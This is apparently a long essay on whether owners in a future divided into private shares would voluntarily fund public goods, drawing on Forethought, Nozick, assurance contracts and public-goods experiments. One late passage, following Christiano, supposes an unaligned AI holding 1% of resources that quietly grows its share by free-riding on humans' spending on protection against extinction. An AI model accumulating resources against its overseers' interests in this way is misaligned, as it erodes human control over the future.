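In the kingdom, the rich pay to help the poor. The owners of distant galaxies might all be rich, so they would need another reason to pool their resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) offers one.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy they will never visit. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with "consensium", Forethought's term for something that everybody values, such as civilisations of happy and flourishing people. Each owner values their own copies a thousand times as much as consensium and cares nothing for anyone else's copies. Without an agreement, they will all make copies. If they agree to make consensium instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain by their own standards.

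Pooling can benefit owners without making them less selfish. The gain is the number of owners divided by how many times more each values their private project than the shared one, so with enough owners the gain can be large even if they are very selfish. By contrast, a bargain between two equal owners with different aims can at most double what each gets.

Forethought then adds ordinary needs. Suppose the world has $100 trillion to spend and 10 billion people, and each person's satisfaction is

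√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is everything that anyone spends on consensium. The square root means that each extra dollar of basics does less good than the one before.

Someone deciding alone spends the first $400 on basics and the rest on copies, because beyond $400 another dollar of basics adds less than the 0.025 that a dollar of copies adds. They spend nothing on consensium, because a dollar of it adds only five trillionths. But if all 10 billion people act together, each dollar that one person gives up brings $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 0.05 to that person. That is more than a dollar of copies adds at any level of spending, and more than a dollar of basics adds after the first $100.

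| Who decides | Basics | Copies of themselves | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The owners would all vote for the arrangement in the bottom row. An owner deciding alone spends $400 of their $10,000 on basics and the other $9,600 on copies, and reaches a satisfaction of 20 + 240 = 260. If they act together, each spends $100 on basics and shares in $99 trillion of consensium, for a satisfaction of 10 + 495 = 505. This is nearly twice as high, even though they give up every copy and most of their spending on basics.

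The gain here is much smaller than a thousandfold because these people value their copies five billion times as much as consensium, and there are only ten billion of them. If only four billion took part, a dollar given up would be worth 0.02 to each, and they would go back to making copies. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion. With ratios in that range, it could matter whether thousands, millions or billions of people hold power.

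This is a problem for anyone who wants to start from today's holdings. In the example with a million galaxies, suppose one owner holds 10,000. If everyone pools, that owner gets the equivalent of 1,000 galaxies of copies, so they do better by keeping what they have. So does anyone else who owns more than a thousandth of the total. Smaller owners can still pool without them, but if ownership becomes as concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect, most of the galaxies may belong to people who would do better by not pooling.

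Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely and keeping one or a few governments able to tax people for the shared goods they vote for. It warns against futures in which individuals fully control their own resources and nobody can make them contribute. Although Forethought offers the best calculations in favour of pooling, it doesn't trust owners to pool their resources unaided.

### Owners who would not change their spending

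All this depends on what people want, and Forethought acknowledges that little is known about what people will want once they are immensely rich. They would need no agreement if they all came to want the same thing, and they would have nothing to fund together if their wants had nothing in common. If their wants partly overlap, a lot depends on how people respond when a good cause becomes cheaper.

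Some people might give a fixed fraction of their money to shared goods, whatever the price. Someone who always gives 5% to good causes will still give 5% when every dollar brings ten billion more. If everyone behaved this way, neither coordination nor the number of people who own the resources would change the share that goes to shared goods. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, because those who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had supposed very rarely give much more. We can picture such a person as two people, one selfish and one not, who have agreed how to split the income.

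Foreign aid gives some support to the same picture. In a discussion of Christiano's kingdom, Wei Dai asked why rich countries tried so little to agree on aid if their citizens saw ending extreme poverty as a shared project. Christiano pointed to an international target of 0.7% of national income, and said that countries are bad at most kinds of agreement. But the United States produces more than a fifth of the world's output and could do a great deal alone, and he accepted that Americans don't want to spend much on aid. Dai added that, by Christiano's reasoning, large countries should give a larger fraction than small ones, because their taxes do more to reduce the problem. But the most generous countries for their size were the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden. Christiano said that he, too, often thinks of people as having an altruistic part with its own budget, although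 he believed that a sense of doing one's share also plays a role.

Foreign aid is a harsh test, since voters may care much less about strangers abroad than about a school in their own town. Even people with fixed budgets for good causes may need partners to fund something that can't be bought in small parts, such as a school.

Spreading ownership can also reduce spending on shared goods if the new owners don't coordinate. Suppose people want a comfortable house and, after that, care only about shared goods. A ruler who owns everything buys one house and spends the rest on shared goods, but ten billion separate owners buy ten billion houses first. Forethought found that, with diminishing returns of this general kind, many uncoordinated owners spend less on shared goods than a single ruler would. Many owners acting together spend the most for most of the preferences it tried, and coordination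 didn't reduce spending on shared goods for any of them.

People might also pool their money for something narrower than the good of everyone, or worse. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to the nation at a hundredth of the value of their own copies, and consensium at a ten-thousandth. To the nationalist, pooling with a billion compatriots is worth 10 million times as much as spending alone on copies, while pooling with all 10 billion people is worth only 1 million times as much. The nationalist will therefore prefer a national treasury to a universal one. People might also agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave great stretches of space as empty nature reserves. Pooling gives a group more of what its members want in common, so the outcome can be no better than those shared wants.

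The reply succeeds within those limits. Even owners who are fairly selfish and agree about little can have good reason to want common institutions, as long as there are many of them, no one holds too much, and they care how much of some shared aim is achieved in total. So the complaint that dividing the future into shares must lead to private estates is too strong.

### Nozick's corporation

Robert Nozick's framework for utopia would allow owners to build such institutions. In an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he told a cautionary story in which ordinary trade in shares produces something very similar to a modern democracy.

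In Nozick's story, the shares are shares in people. Some people who want more money divide their rights over themselves into many separate rights, including the right to choose their clothes, their job, and which willing person to marry, and offer some of them for sale. At first people buy these rights as a joke. Then buyers notice that some are useful, such as the right to decide which drugs a person may take, how much of their income goes to which purposes, and when they must fight. Nozick calls these drug rights, tax rights and draft rights.

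A few sellers find that one buyer, or a small group, has bought nearly all the shares they sold in themselves and now controls their lives. Later sellers therefore limit how many shares anyone may hold in them. Over time ownership becomes so dispersed that strangers hold constant meetings about one person's hairstyle and another's lifestyle. To end the chaos, everyone gathers for a convention, and after three days of trading each person owns exactly one share in every right over every person, including themselves. A single meeting can now decide everything, with one vote each. Young people join by signing over all the shares in themselves and receive a small share in everyone in return.

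Nozick called the result *demoktesis*, from the Greek words for "people" and "possession", and described it as "ownership of the people, by the people, and for the people". It is recognisably a democratic state with its usual powers. No single person dominates another any longer, but other people still have as much power over each individual as they did before the convention.

Nozick wanted readers to look afresh at the democratic state and see how much it takes from each person. He follows the story with one about a slave whose cruel master becomes kinder by stages, then demands only three sevenths of the slave's wages, and finally hands control to 10,000 people who let the slave vote alongside them. He challenges readers to say at which stage the slave became free. He argues that one vote in ten thousand gives a person very little control over decisions about their own life.

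Some readers have taken the corporation as a defence of selling oneself. The Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) rejects that reading and treats the story as an allegory of how state power expands. It is right about the story's purpose but gives little attention to Nozick's remark that when people end up under a few owners through voluntary sales from a fair start, the result is "not unjust", even if some find it intolerable.

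The state in the story doesn't begin with everyone's consent either. A few malcontents refuse to sign. Some directors want to lock them up, and others claim that they have already consented by growing up under the corporation's protection, which hardly anyone believes. The rest tell the malcontents that they may leave, although no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. The malcontents ask to stay, buy land and live independently, but the corporation refuses. Schwember Augier (2016), in *Demoktesis*, argues that Nozick's principles allow at most a state with holes in its territory around everyone who never agreed to join. He also finds the comparison with slavery exaggerated, because the democracies Nozick attacks protect many of the liberties he defends.

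Owners who pool galaxies are in a better position than the people in the story, because they can hand over land and energy without giving anyone a say over their clothes or their marriages. If they keep some of their resources, they can also refuse to hand over more. On Nozick's principles, such an institution is legitimate as long as everyone who joins has chosen to.

He even described how people might push for one without violating anyone's rights. Those who want a larger state could refuse to trade or mix with anyone who stays out, until staying out is worse than joining. The result would look much like a state, except that each person could still refuse to take part. Nozick doubted that this would work in a large society. The people outside could trade with one another and offer members good money to break the boycott in secret, and others would quit too once they saw the defectors doing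 well.

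## Whether voluntary contributions would pay for shared institutions

Nozick's boycott would fail because each member could gain by quietly breaking it. A voluntary fund for a shared institution can fail the same way, even when everyone wants the institution.

In the town without a school, 400 savers could each put in $50,000 to raise the $20 million it costs. If the school is worth $150,000 to each of them and all 400 pay, each comes out $100,000 ahead. But if the others will raise enough without one saver, she can keep her $50,000 and still have the school. If they will fall well short, her $50,000 won't build it. Paying makes sense for her only if the fund would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. Economists call it *free-riding* when people leave others to pay for something they also value. The nobles in Christiano's kingdom were in the same position as the savers.

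Owners who want a distant galaxy to hold a flourishing civilisation can't exclude people who don't contribute, the way a school can turn away the children of parents who didn't pay, because nobody can stop a person from being glad that the civilisation exists.

Jonathan Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, points out that free-riding also discourages people who would happily pay their share, because they know some people will hold back and doubt that enough others will contribute. A contract can reassure these doubters, but it is much harder to design one that also makes free-riders pay.

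### Contracts that take effect only if others sign

An *assurance contract* is an agreement to contribute only if enough others do too. In the strictest form, nobody pays unless all 400 savers sign. A saver who refuses then gets no school, so free-riding gains nothing, and anyone who values the school at more than $50,000 has reason to sign.

But a single refusal voids the contract. If each saver has a 99% chance of signing, the chance that all 400 sign is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. With a million owners who are each 99.999% likely to sign, ten will refuse on average, and the chance that all of them sign is one in 22,000. A saver may refuse because she has no children, because she misread the letter, or because she hopes the others will offer her better terms. Anomaly notes that negotiators in very large groups can find it impossible to tell free-riders from honest holdouts. He quotes David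 Hume, who wrote in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand can't because each looks for an excuse to leave the cost to the rest.

The organiser could settle for 90%. A few refusals would no longer matter, but each person could then hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought worked out when signing such a contract makes sense. Suppose 1,000 people each receive an offer to pay $1 if at least 900 sign. To keep the sums simple, any money beyond the first $900 goes to waste. Let G be what the project is worth to each person in dollars. For any one person, there are three possibilities:

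- Fewer than 899 of the others sign. The contract fails whatever she does, and she pays nothing.
- Exactly 899 of the others sign. Her signature decides the matter, and signing gains her G − 1.
- At least 900 of the others sign. The project would go ahead without her, so signing costs her $1 and changes nothing.

She should therefore sign if

P(exactly 899 others sign) × (G − 1) > P(900 or more others sign).

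For signing to benefit her, the chance that her signature is decisive times her net gain must exceed the chance that she pays for a project that would have gone ahead without her. Suppose each of the other 999 people has a 90% chance of signing. The chance that exactly 899 sign is about 4.2%, and the chance that 900 or more sign is about 48.9%. Her net gain, G − 1, must then be at least 48.9/4.2, or about 11.6, so the project must be worth about 12.6 times what it costs her. The school is worth only three times what it costs her.

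Even with a gain that large, the contract goes through only slightly more than half the time, and people sign less often if the gain is smaller. In Forethought's own example, the project is worth nine times its cost, each person's chance of signing settles at about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

With more people, each one is less likely to be decisive. The number of signers typically differs from its average by an amount that grows with the square root of the population, so the chance of hitting any exact number shrinks at the same rate. The gain each person needs therefore grows with the square root too, and with a hundred times as many people, each needs a gain about ten times as large.

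A larger population also raises more money, which works in the opposite direction. If people value consensium by how much of it exists, the gain from a successful contract grows in proportion to the population, faster than the gain each person needs to justify signing. The table below shows how selfish people can be before a contract stops working, keeping the 90% threshold and the 90% chance of signing. Its last two columns give the highest value owners can place on their private projects, as a multiple of the value they place on consensium, and still benefit from the contract or from a compulsory tax.

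| People | Gain needed, as a multiple of the cost | Limit with the contract | Limit with a tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 71 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 38 | 235 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 377 | 2,400 | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 37,600 | 240,000 | 10 billion |

The million galaxy owners who valued their own copies a thousand times as much as consensium could probably fund it through a contract. Each would gain 900 times the cost, and the contract would succeed about four times in five. The ten billion people who valued their copies five billion times as much could not. Every one of them would vote for the tax, but each would gain only 1.8 times the cost, and a contract would need a gain of 37,600 times the cost. The ratios that Forethought finds most plausible lie between these two cases, so contracts might or might not be enough.

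The calculation assumes that everyone decides at the same moment without talking. If people decided one after another, 100 of the 1,000 could announce that they won't sign, the other 900 would each know that their own signature was essential, and the project would go ahead. But everyone would want to be one of the 100. The economist David McEvoy observes that most coalitions formed to pay for a public good don't need everybody, so in theory members should try to opt out first and leave the cost to whoever hasn't yet decided.

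### Bonuses and matching funds

A *dominant assurance contract* pays a small bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. With 1,000 people and the same chances as before, a ten-cent bonus lowers the gain that each person needs from 12.6 times the cost to about 11.5. A one-dollar bonus would lower it to about 1.5, which is low enough for the school. But the organiser would then owe nearly $900 whenever the contract failed. The project itself costs $900, so anyone who can risk that much could pay for it directly.

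Forethought also points out that the bonus has little effect on the free-rider's main motive, which is to get the project for nothing, because the bonus pays out only if the project doesn't happen. When a contract needs every signature, people already have a good reason to sign. The bonus adds another, but a single refusal is still enough to stop the contract from taking effect.

*Quadratic funding* rewards projects that many people support. The organiser takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots together and squares the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only (√100)² = $100. Each small donor therefore brings in far more than a dollar, which is a strong reason to give. But the 100 donors put in only $100, and the other $9,900 has to come from a matching fund. Governments could fill such a fund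 from taxes. If the fund relied on voluntary contributions from owners, each owner would have the same reason to let others pay for it as they had to let others pay for the project.

### Refusing to come to the meeting

All these schemes have to attract people who can say no. Economists had designed schemes that, in theory, solved free-riding by leading everybody to pay a suitable amount. Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, pointed out that these designs assumed everyone would take part. The schemes often fail when people can stay out and still enjoy the result.

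The best-known schemes are designed to reach a Lindahl outcome, in which each person pays a price that matches how much they value the good, so that everyone wants the same amount of it. Suppose two farmers with 3 and 4 units of money can build a flood wall. Saijo and Yamato measure a person's satisfaction as the money they keep plus a multiple of the natural logarithm of the wall's size. The multiple is 2 for the first farmer and 3 for the second. If both take part, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3, leaving each with 1 and building a wall of size 5. The first farmer's satisfaction is 1 + 2 ln 5 = 4.22, and the second's is 1 + 3 ln 5 = 5.83.

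If the first farmer stays at home, the second pays 3 for a smaller wall. The first keeps all 3 of his units, and his satisfaction is 3 + 2 ln 3 = 5.20, which is higher than if he took part. If the second stays at home instead, the first pays 2, and the second's satisfaction is 4 + 3 ln 2 = 6.08, which is also higher than if he took part. So each would rather let the other build the wall alone.

The person who would pay least usually has the strongest reason to stay out, because the good shrinks least without them. Bigger groups make the problem worse. Saijo and Yamato also studied people who weigh private spending against the shared good. In a group of two, the smallest contributor may take part if private spending gets less than half the weight. The limit falls to about 3% in a group of ten and about 0.01% in a group of a thousand, and hardly anybody cares so little about their own spending.

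They then proved a broader result about schemes in which existing members never pay more in total because someone new has joined. For any such scheme, there are some combinations of preferences and resources for which someone will not want to take part.

The theorem rules out a scheme that is guaranteed to work for every group, but a scheme may still work for some groups. It assumes that people know one another's preferences and wealth, and that nobody can cancel the good when one person refuses. An organiser who could cancel the wall, and could stop the others from building it themselves, would get everyone to join, but would need a good deal of power over the owners. The theory also predicts less cooperation than Saijo, Yamato and others had found in their experiments, where cooperation emerged through spite. Saijo and Yamato left that discrepancy for later work.

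Wakayama and Yamato later found that when people are free to opt out, simple voluntary giving may produce more of a public good than any scheme designed to be efficient. So an elaborate scheme for pooling galaxies might do worse than asking for donations.

Owners who expect to solve the problem by bargaining can appeal to the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) replied that people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. The results in their simple model range from extremely wasteful to fully efficient, but even a very small transaction cost is enough to undo the efficient result. They describe a kind of coercion that restores it.

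A defender of Coase can object that a public good isn't really anyone's property, since nobody can keep others from enjoying it. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, therefore consider something that its owners can refuse to share. Two families live on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, they gain 48 − 32 = 16, or 8 each.

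Suppose family A refuses to discuss buying a cable together. Family B can buy one alone and sell A access afterwards, with the two splitting the value of A's access equally. The good cable would leave B with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4, and the poor one with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5, so B buys the poor one. Family A ends with 10, more than the 8 it would have had by cooperating. If both families refuse, they have no cable at all. One of the economists used to rent a house on such an island near Stockholm, where the neighbour wanted electricity but the landlord wouldn't contribute. The outcome was not yet known.

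The example assumes that A can ignore every offer until B has bought the cable, and that A makes no offer itself. Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that the second assumption is debatable. But the example shows that secure property isn't enough. Owners who built a common network of relay stations could charge latecomers for using it, and some owners would still prefer to be latecomers.

### What people do in experiments

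People often cooperate more than these theories predict, and economists have measured how much. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Members could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid each of the four 0.4 tokens for every token put in. In a round, each member earned 32 tokens if everyone gave everything and 20 if everyone kept everything, but a member who kept everything while the other three gave everything earned 44.

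In the final round, between 53% and 75% of the players gave nothing, and most of the rest gave little. Fehr and Gächter also ran rounds in which players could see what the others had given and pay to punish them. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of them. Average contributions then stayed between 50% and 95% of the tokens, depending on the version. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of the players gave everything in the last round.

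People punished even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so a punisher was very unlikely to benefit later from the target's better behaviour. A selfish player would never have punished under those conditions, and potential free-riders apparently knew that their partners weren't selfish.

Without punishment, giving tends to decline. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who want to contribute, but somewhat less than others do. If everyone aims a little below the average, the average keeps falling. A fund that relies on voluntary contributions may therefore struggle even when people are willing to give.

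Punishment can also raise contributions and still leave people worse off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on 360 versions of the game, played by 7,100 people recruited online. The versions varied in 14 features, including group size (from 2 to 20), the number of rounds and whether players could chat. Each game with punishment had an otherwise identical game without it. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80%. But on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes everything, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, because punishing cost both sides money. In a second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could just about have been chance.

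Results varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one setting and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether the players could talk to each other. The next best was whether they had to take their money out of the common project or put it in.

The 73% that people gave with no threat of punishment is some reason for optimism. But these groups had at most 20 members, who played briefly, for small sums, and for a good that paid them personally. The owners who would need to pool galaxies might number in the millions or billions, and most of what they would fund would benefit others.

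### Repeated dealings, AI agents and norms

Most people deal with their neighbours more than once. In Fehr and Gächter's game, someone who cheats by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything gains 12 tokens in that round. If the others then stop contributing, the cheat earns 12 fewer tokens in every later round. Cheating then loses tokens on average, as long as each round is more likely than not to be followed by another.

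Time can also help. The economists Battaglini and Palfrey note that charities leave fund drives open for weeks or months and that treaties take years to gather ratifications, which lets people see how much support there is before they commit. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) found that people can discipline free-riders by threatening to leave a group, even when the group plays only once. Forethought spent less time on arrangements with several rounds but thinks one of them might work.

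A million people can't make the four players' threat. If everyone stops contributing as soon as one person cheats, a single cheat ends the arrangement. If the group tolerates a few cheats, each member can hope to be one of them. Distance makes this harder, because owners in different galaxies might wait millions of years to learn who had paid.

Very capable AI agents could remove some obstacles by negotiating with everyone at almost no cost, checking whether others had kept their promises, and binding their owners to a deal. An organiser who could predict everybody's answer could offer a contract only to people certain to accept, so even a contract that needed every signature might succeed. Forethought was initially optimistic about voluntary contracts for reasons like these, but changed its mind.

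It raises the concern that an owner could alter her own mind so that she no longer wanted the shared good. The organiser would see that she would refuse to contribute and leave her out of the contract. The others would then pay for the good, and she would benefit by her original values. Everyone else has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, nobody is left to pay. The organiser could promise in advance to offer the deal to everyone who had ever cared about the good, and to cancel the deal if any of them refused. Then nobody would gain by altering themselves. But an owner might do so before the organiser made the promise, so the two sides would race to commit first.

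Few people would want to stop caring about something just to save money, and it may never be possible to change one's values so precisely. In a simpler version of the trick, an owner could irreversibly instruct her AI agent never to contribute to anything, without changing what she cares about. This is what family A did with the cable. An AI that makes promises easy to make and check does the same for refusals.

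Social norms can also make people contribute. Fehr and Gächter mention the 1984 miners' strike in Britain, when communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams and bands and made them sing alone in chapel. Forethought thinks such pressure works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which may leave out most of the people whose money a project needs. Norms are also hard to renegotiate if they are too demanding or too harshly enforced, and a community may enforce norms unrelated to the common good.

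Forethought is more hopeful about *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an idea from decision theory. If the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains enormous numbers of beings who reason much as you do, your choice is evidence of what they will choose. If you pay for consensium, they probably will too, and if you free-ride, so will they. Even a person who ruled the world would have a reason to contribute, so this kind of cooperation wouldn't need power to be widely spread. But it works only for people who treat such evidence as a reason to act, not for those who count only what their choice will cause.

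### Small holders who let large ones pay

Free-riding can also change who owns what. Christiano listed this among the ways strategy-stealing can fail, because small groups have less reason than large ones to pay for protections that everyone needs.

Suppose one owner holds 60 units out of 100, and four others hold 10 each. Monitoring that would prevent a disaster costs 12 units, and without it, everyone has a 30% chance of losing everything. The monitoring is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 units to the large owner, who will pay for it alone if nobody else does. It is worth only 3 units to each small owner, so none of them would pay for it alone, and they can all see that the large owner will.

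After paying, the large owner holds 48 of the remaining 88 units. Their share has fallen from 60% to about 55%, and each small owner's has risen from 10% to about 11%. If nobody's holdings have grown when the watch comes up for renewal, it is worth 0.3 × 48 = 14.4 to the large owner, who pays again and drops to 47%. When it comes up a third time, it is worth only 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 to them, less than it costs. Nobody pays alone, so all five run the 30% risk. All five would be better off if they split the cost in proportion to their holdings.

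In a case like Christiano's, the small owner would be an unaligned AI with 1% of the resources. If humans spent 5 of their 99 units on protecting everyone from extinction, the AI's share would rise to 1/95, or about 1.05%. One such contribution hardly matters, but many would add up. The AI wouldn't need to do anything clever to gain share this way, and the humans' own AI systems could be just as competitive and still be unable to prevent it. This is therefore a problem for the forecast that humans will keep their 99%, but it doesn't mean that the AI systems failed the test.

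Protection is worth more to those who have more to lose, so a large owner may pay for it alone. But large owners can also be the ones who hold back, like the owner of 10,000 galaxies who would lose by pooling them. Consensium is worth no more to a large owner than to a small one, and an agreement to give everything takes far more from the large owner.

### Keeping a power to tax

These problems are Forethought's main reason for wanting to keep some power to tax. It acknowledges, though, that governments may never fund things that only a minority values, and that they tax people who don't care about what the money buys.

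If Forethought is right, some owners in a future divided by shares will want an institution, understand that everyone would gain from it, and still not pay. Defenders of such a future therefore can't assume that owners will pool their resources whenever they want an institution. Voluntary pooling could still build a lot, including schools, clubs and common projects among people who know one another, and even some enormous projects whose supporters care enough about them. But someone would have to be able to make owners pay for the shared goods they value least relative to their private projects.

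The timing matters because owners who start without the power to tax may never create it. If they had to found a government by consent, each owner would want everyone else to accept the tax while staying outside it, just as each farmer would rather leave the flood wall to the others. Existing states already tax their citizens, so keeping that power would be easier than rebuilding it after owners had scattered across space with full control of what they held.

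The number of governments matters too. Suppose ten billion people divide into a million independent states of ten thousand each. A state that taxes all its citizens turns each person's dollar into $10,000 of the shared good. The tax is worthwhile to them if they value their private projects a few thousand times as much as the shared good, but not if they value them a few million times as much. In that case the states would have to agree to contribute together, and each could free-ride on the others as individuals can.

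The tax might also be large. In Forethought's example, the ten billion owners would vote to put 99% of everything into consensium. Each would then have sole control over only about 1% of what they owned, and their influence over the rest would depend on how the government counted their votes.

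## Whether institutions built from shares would be democratic

Suppose a hundred owners have solved the funding problem by agreeing to put everything they hold into a common treasury. One of them, Ruth, holds 50 of the 100 units. The other 99 hold the remaining 50, or just over half a unit each. They still have to decide how to allocate votes, and that decision will largely determine who controls the treasury.

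### Votes by contribution and votes by head

They could vote like shareholders in a company, with one vote for each unit contributed and a majority needed to pass anything. Ruth has exactly half the votes, so the other 99 can never pass anything she opposes, even if they all agree. She can pass whatever she likes with the support of just one of them.

Game theorists measure this kind of power by supposing that members support a proposal one at a time, in random order, and calculating how often each member's support completes a majority. If Ruth comes first, she has only half the votes, and the next person completes the majority. If she comes anywhere else, the people before her don't have a majority and she completes one. She comes first one time in 100, so she completes the majority 99 times in 100. The table gives the same calculation for other holdings, with the other 99 members sharing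 the rest equally.

| Ruth's units, out of 100 | How often she tips the vote |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 42% |
| 49 | 96% |
| 50 | 99% |
| 51 | Always |

With 10 units, her influence is roughly proportional to her share. With 49, the others could in theory overrule her, but only if 98 of the 99 voted together.

If each member has one vote, Ruth supplies half of the treasury's 100 units and has a hundredth of the votes. Let v be the value to a member of a unit spent by the majority, relative to a unit she spends exactly as she wishes. If the treasury can't start without Ruth, joining gives her 100v and staying out gives her 50, so she joins if v is above 1/2. For a member with half a unit, the threshold is about 1/200. If the others will go ahead without Ruth, she joins only if she prefers their choices to her own.

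Suppose v is a tenth and the 99 go ahead without Ruth. Their treasury of 50 units is worth 5 to each of them, ten times what they had alone. Ruth keeps her 50 units and also gets 5 from the treasury's work, for a total of 55. To bring her in, the others would have to promise to spend at least 50 units on her projects, because she could spend that much on them without joining. So the 99 can have a democratic institution, but it will govern only half of the resources.

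They could also ask everyone for the same amount, half a unit each, and give everyone one vote. The treasury then holds 50 units, and Ruth owns 49.5 of the 50 left outside it, which she can use to influence the other members. *Wealth and Power* (Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, 2023) gives the example of Walmart, which cannot vote in elections but spent between $6 million and $8 million a year on lobbying over the previous decade. It lobbied against a higher federal minimum wage and for food stamps, which bring it about $13 billion a year in sales, a significant share of them to its own employees.

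The charter would also need a rule about leaving. If Ruth can withdraw her 50 units whenever she loses a vote, she can threaten to do so before every vote, but if she can't, she has more reason never to join. Democracies avoid much of this problem because rich citizens are members by default, although they can still move abroad or move their money.

### People who bring nothing to the treasury

Everyone in the example so far owns something. The savers who pool their money for a school might well admit the children of a family that couldn't pay, but that family would have no vote on what the school teaches, what it charges next year, or whether it stays open.

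A treasury that controls much of the future would make rules about more than schools. It might decide who may send ships and where, which weapons people may build, and what kinds of minds they may create. Those rules would also bind people without shares, so an institution that represented only contributors would exclude many of the people it governed, even in a country as rich as the United States.

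The contributors could give everybody a vote, but Christiano's kingdom shows how much that would cost them. Out of generosity, the nobles there would choose a 45% tax, which leaves each peasant with $5.50 a day. If the peasants voted on the rate, cared only about their own income, and knew that the nobles could walk away, they would choose just under 90%, the most the nobles would accept. Each peasant would then have nearly $10, almost double what the nobles' tax provides. If the nobles couldn't walk away, the peasants could take everything and have about $11 each. These figures assume, as Christiano does, that taxes don't reduce anyone's pre-tax income.

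Children born after the division are in a similar position. They get what their parents choose to leave them, which is nothing if their parents own nothing. If the charter lasts for thousands of years, nearly everyone who lives under it will have been born after the founders signed it. Existing democracies don't give unborn people a vote either, but each generation gets equal votes when it grows up, whatever its parents leave it. Even in Nozick's corporation, young people could become members by signing over the shares in themselves. But in a fully automated economy nobody would pay much for a share in another person's work, so a young person without property would have little to trade for membership.

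### Freeman's comparison with feudalism

The philosopher Samuel Freeman argued in *Illiberal Libertarians* (2001) that power assembled from private contracts is different from political authority, however useful its services. He was arguing that libertarianism, the view that the law should do little besides protect people's persons, property and contracts, isn't a kind of liberalism, though both its supporters and its critics usually assume it is.

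Freeman wrote that political power in a liberal state is public. It belongs to offices that outlast the people in them. Officials hold it in trust and must use it impartially for the good of everyone they govern. Citizens therefore have a reason to obey beyond fear of the police. Freeman added that modern liberals require democracy, because people's interests are safer if each person has a share of political authority.

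Freeman contrasted this with Nozick's minimal state, which grows out of companies selling protection. Customers sign separate contracts with whichever company suits them, until one company dominates. Freeman granted that such a company could have settled offices and survive its founders. But it owes its customers only what each has paid for, and its managers answer to its owners. He asked readers to guess how a private health insurer would interpret an unclear clause in a patient's contract once it had signed up all the local doctors and no longer feared competitors. Nozick's company protects outsiders from its customers, but not from each other.

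Freeman thought this closely resembled feudalism, by which he meant a system in which political power is private property and people's duties to their rulers come from a web of personal agreements. He acknowledged two differences. Libertarians reject serfdom, and a lord and his vassal owed each other loyalty as well as performance of the contract.

Freeman also considered the reply that lawyers and bank trustees sell their services under contract and still have to put their clients first. He answered that they have this duty because public law imposes it and doesn't let them sign it away, but Nozick's company has no authority above it to impose such a duty.

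How much of this applies to a common treasury depends on how the owners set it up. Ruth's treasury, with votes by contribution, is a company in Freeman's sense. A treasury that everyone founds together on the same terms looks more like what he was defending. He explained that by a social contract, liberals mean an imagined agreement among equals, of everyone with everyone else, to form a political community whose government acts for all of them. Owners who signed such a charter, admitted everybody and forbade the officers to favor some members over others would have answered most of his objections. But they would not be equals, because Ruth can refuse to sign until the terms suit her, while a person with nothing would only hurt herself by refusing.

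Other writers give Freeman's history some support. In *Property and Political Power* (2021), Claassen relies on the historian Rafe Blaufarb, who described the French Revolution's attack on feudalism as an attempt to separate private property from political power. Claassen doubts that anyone can fully separate the two, and thinks the separation has seriously eroded. Bennett and colleagues recount that before the Revolution, people took it for granted that wealth and power went together. Most thinkers in the city republics of Greece, Rome and medieval Italy believed that many people could share power only where many shared the wealth.

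### Cordelli's case and the reply from contracts

Chiara Cordelli (2020), in *The Privatized State*, reached a related conclusion from Immanuel Kant's philosophy. Suppose there is no state, and two neighbours both claim a field. Each may argue honestly, but each claim is only one person's judgment, which can't bind the other. A warlord who settled the quarrel would only impose a third judgment. On this view, people have secure rights only when an institution that acts in everybody's name decides what those rights are.

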